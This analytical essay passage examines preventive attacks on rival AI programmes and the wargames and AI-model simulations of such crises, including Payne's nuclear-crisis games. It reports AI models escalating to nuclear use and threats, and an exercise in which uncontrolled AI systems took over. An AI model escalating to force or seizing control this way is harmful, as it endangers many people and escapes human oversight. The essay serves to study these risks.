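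The programme can bring an attack forward while it is still under way. Suppose that in February Red announces measures that will cut the chance of a successful raid from 80% to 40% by June. Without the announcement, Blue would wait for the June report even if it was almost sure about the project, because a raid in June would work just as well as one in February. After the announcement, a raid in June would no longer be worth making, so Blue's cabinet should bomb in February if it is more than 62.5% sure.

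If Blue's belief were 30%, however, it would not bomb in either month, so the announcement would change nothing. Resilience is therefore safest to build early, while rivals still doubt there is anything to attack, and most dangerous to build in the middle of a crisis. Governments tend to build it late, because voters and treasuries rarely pay for protection until the danger is obvious.

Red's choice of protective measures also affects how much warning Blue gets. Red could store copies of its checkpoints elsewhere in a few days without attracting attention, while building a bunker would give Blue years in which to act. Mazarr's list of measures includes dispersing, hardening and duplicating parts of the AI industry, which a rival could watch and get used to, but also concealing them, which would leave the rival guessing about what else was hidden. He would combine these measures with a formal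 American promise not to attack China's AI projects and with more openness about American intentions, which is hard to reconcile with concealment.

Since the attacks of 2026, a cloud company that spreads its machines over more sites can cite the strikes at Sasovo or in the Gulf as its reason, so nobody needs to suspect a bid for superintelligence. A company that was making such a bid could give the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification can frighten a rival.

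Both camps appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike first. Mazarr replies that the peace rested on weapons that could survive an attack and guarantee retaliation. Both accounts are accurate, because the superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. Protecting a data centre could be like protecting either one. If a state would use its AI mainly to defend itself, protecting the data centre is like hiding a submarine and steadies the rivalry. If the AI could disarm the state's rivals, protecting it is more like building a missile shield before an attack. Red's company could probably use the same chips for either purpose.

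## Exercises and simulated crises

No government has yet had to choose between attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI project and letting it finish. Researchers study how people might make that choice by putting them into invented crises and recording what they recommend. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, describes wargames as a way to examine human judgement under uncertainty and competitive pressure. Wargames can show which arguments persuade people when time is short, and what people want to know before they commit themselves.

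A game can't show how likely a real strike is, because it starts from a crisis that may never happen. If half of all groups attacked in a scenario with a 2% chance of arising, the chance of such an attack would be 1%, but nobody knows how likely the scenario really is. The players also lose nothing if they start a war. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong bias towards action. People who have set aside time to play out a crisis rarely want to spend it waiting for better intelligence.

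### Twelve months to respond

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise. Participants acted as senior American officials. A simulated national security adviser led the meeting, staffs presented possible courses of action, and the group recommended one to the president.

The crisis unfolded in two turns. American intelligence first reported that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for direct government support, because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company said amounted to AGI.

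Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would require the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

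The participants discussed countering China's progress, but also speeding up America's own with investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data. Those who wanted a fast or aggressive response therefore did not necessarily support an attack.

The link between time and advice is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every group had the same scenario, so the participants supplied the differences in urgency themselves. Someone who already favoured a hard line on China may have adopted the definition of AGI that made the matter urgent, in which case changing the deadline would not have changed the advice.

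In the second turn, American officials faced roughly the situation that Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous. The United States might already have AGI, and its rival might be a year or less from it. The participants weren't sure of either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage. In Blue's case, that would be like asking for the June report before the cyber agency loses its access, when waiting for evidence is most valuable.

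Two Moonshots belongs to a larger series. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour sessions covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven says the series is meant to improve preparedness rather than to make predictions.

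In Breakwater, a RAND game from April 2026, two players manage the AI rivalry between the United States and China, and the rules allow preventive attacks. Because the option is in the rules, players who might never have raised it in a meeting will consider it. How often they choose it will depend largely on the gains and losses the designers assign to it. Likewise, the invented figures for Blue's cabinet illustrate what follows from a set of assumptions but can't be used to test whether those assumptions are right.

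### Races played to the end

The game Intelligence Rising simulates years of an AI race. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and AI companies, all trying to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert asked the three senior facilitators what patterns they had noticed.

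Cyber operations were widespread in these games, especially for espionage, and the theft of model weights or secret methods was one of the most common events. Open force usually came later, though players sometimes used it before the endgame, mostly over Taiwan. The facilitators also describe races that split into national blocs, in which the losing side took military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

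This order of events makes sense for a state that is behind, since theft can narrow the gap without starting a war. But a strike to prevent deployment comes after training has ended, when bombing achieves much less. If governments behaved like these players, they would attack only once it was nearly futile.

They may not behave like that, because the game ended when the race did, so a team that attacked in the last hour didn't have to play through the war that would follow. The facilitators' accounts also rely on memory, and people remember a missile strike better than a negotiation. Still, the experience made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and they came to see agreements that guarantee each state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome.

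Surprisingly, several teams in the games often reached transformative AI at the same time, so none gained a monopoly. A laggard would sometimes have attacked to prevent a monopoly that would not have emerged anyway.

In one session of another series, the AI Futures exercises, the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence. The player for China would accept neither American dominance through AI nor a takeover by uncontrolled AI systems. The other players mostly acted as they expected their governments and companies to act in reality. One participant recalls that the AI systems won easily. In an earlier session, the American government feared AI instead, and it led an international pause that kept people in control.

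China had little to bargain with because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. In the earlier session, even economic partners such as Brazil had refused to support China's counterproposal to the American plan because they were afraid to oppose the United States. This time, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. Another person involved in the exercise thought China should have pushed harder and sooner for a deal. On this account, China had mostly lost its chance to negotiate before the game began, but it could still use force.

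During the session, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and Taiwan adds four a month. If strikes destroy 60 units, a month of Taiwanese production rises from 4% of existing computing power to 10%. A government planning to bomb data centres would therefore have to consider who would control the replacements, and might soon face a second crisis over Taiwan.

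One exercise is weak evidence, and this one depended on a few people's ideas of how China would act. Such ideas are hard to get right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it difficult to switch between playing presidents from different parties.

Including real Chinese participants avoids that problem but reveals another, which is that one side can misread the other's signals. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The same could happen if Blue decided to wait for the June report but moved its bombers forward in case the news was bad. Blue's cabinet would regard this as patience, but Red's government might conclude that an attack was coming and consider striking first.

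### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

AI models can play through a simulated crisis many times at little expense. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had intended. The opponent saw the result but could not tell that it was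 an accident.

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline and could last 40 turns. The models did very differently in the other 12, which had a deadline. The table leaves out three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

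Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. In a 12-turn game against Claude, GPT-5.2 was losing badly at turn 11, and Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike, which makes that attack preemptive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing actions that were already extreme.

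Another scenario pitted a rising power against a declining one and included a warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne found reasoning about windows of opportunity in every one of these games and treats it as support for theories of power transition. But the idea was already in the models' instructions, and Claude cited the instruction as its reason to press ahead. Claude was also playing the *rising* power, which has an incentive to wait in Fearon's model.

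GPT-5.2 stayed fairly restrained and lost in these power-transition games, which had no fixed last turn. There were too few games to be sure, but a warning that the chance might pass seemed to affect it much less than knowing exactly when the game would end.

The difference matters because no reprisals can follow an attack on the final turn. Suppose an attack gains 3 points at once but brings reprisals that take away 1 point in each later turn. With ten turns left, the attacker ends up 7 points worse off, but on the last turn it gains 3. Blue's May deadline is different because it would end Blue's access to the company's networks, but Red could still retaliate in June. The games with a deadline are closer to the situation of a government that believes its independence will end when the rival's AI arrives, and so sees little future left to protect.

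GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, all in games with a deadline. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would have happened only about 3% of the time. But the games with a deadline also had different stories and stakes, including threats to a regime's survival. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

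League and Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result when they simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Their AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

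League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation that others attribute to the models. With only a few runs of each version, they cannot be sure. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players choose from a list and whether the designers set the players' goals. If they are right, a deadline may matter mostly because it changes a vague aim into a test that a player must pass by a certain turn.

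### Models as advisers

Payne's results are poor evidence of how governments would behave. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis. Real leaders have families, cabinets and countries to lose, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained people in 1962. But he also notes that 80 years without nuclear use may be partly due to luck.

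The results also matter for officials who ask a model for advice. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. If Blue's cyber chief asked a model like GPT-5.2 what to do about Red's company, the answer might depend on whether the question mentioned that access would end in May. The deadline is relevant and should affect the answer. But if mentioning it changed the advice from cautious to aggressive while the evidence about Red stayed the same, whoever wrote the question would have great influence over the cabinet. The cabinet could check for this by asking the question several times, with May, with December and with no date, and comparing the answers.

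Asking the same model the same question repeatedly would not help much because, as League and Dawson point out, repetition measures a model's answer more precisely but leaves its bias in place. Models can also repeat history instead of reasoning about the case at hand. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. A model that advised Blue to strike might similarly be repeating the story of Osirak, with little regard for how easily Red could copy its weights.

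*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and language models the same two-move crisis game, and the two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. In a simulated Taiwan crisis described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI version of the American National Security Council offered a broad range of responses, including some that the human players had missed but would have adopted. It also ignored some of the questions it was asked. Both studies used models that are now old, so they are more useful as examples of what to test than as a guide to current systems.

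### Changing only the deadline

The exercises differ too much for anyone to combine their results into an estimate of how a closing window affects decisions.

| Exercise | Who played | How an attack could arise | What differed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | People acting as American officials | In discussion of options from their staffs | The participants |
| Intelligence Rising | People acting as governments and companies | As a move by a team | The participants and the course of the race |
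| AI Futures | People acting as governments, companies and AI systems | As a move by a player | Which government feared AI |
| Payne | AI models | From a list of 30 actions | The deadline and the story together |
| League and Dawson | AI models | As a move that the model thought of | One side's weapons, then its goal |

None of these exercises varied only the deadline. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used a more suitable method. In its crisis games, experienced players faced rivals whose level of AI was assigned at random. The same method would work for a deadline. Half the players would learn that their country's means of attack will expire in May, and the other half that it will expire in December. Both groups would receive identical evidence about the rival.

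Such a test could be small. Suppose 30% of players favour a strike when they have until December, and a May deadline raises this to 60%. A researcher would need about 40 independent answers for each deadline to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each group gave a single answer, that would take 80 sessions. But if participants wrote down their advice privately before the discussion, 80 people would be enough. That is about six sessions of the usual RAND size, the same number Two Moonshots had. The exercise Stokes proposes for American officials could include the same comparison, and its participants would be closer to the people who would actually give the advice.
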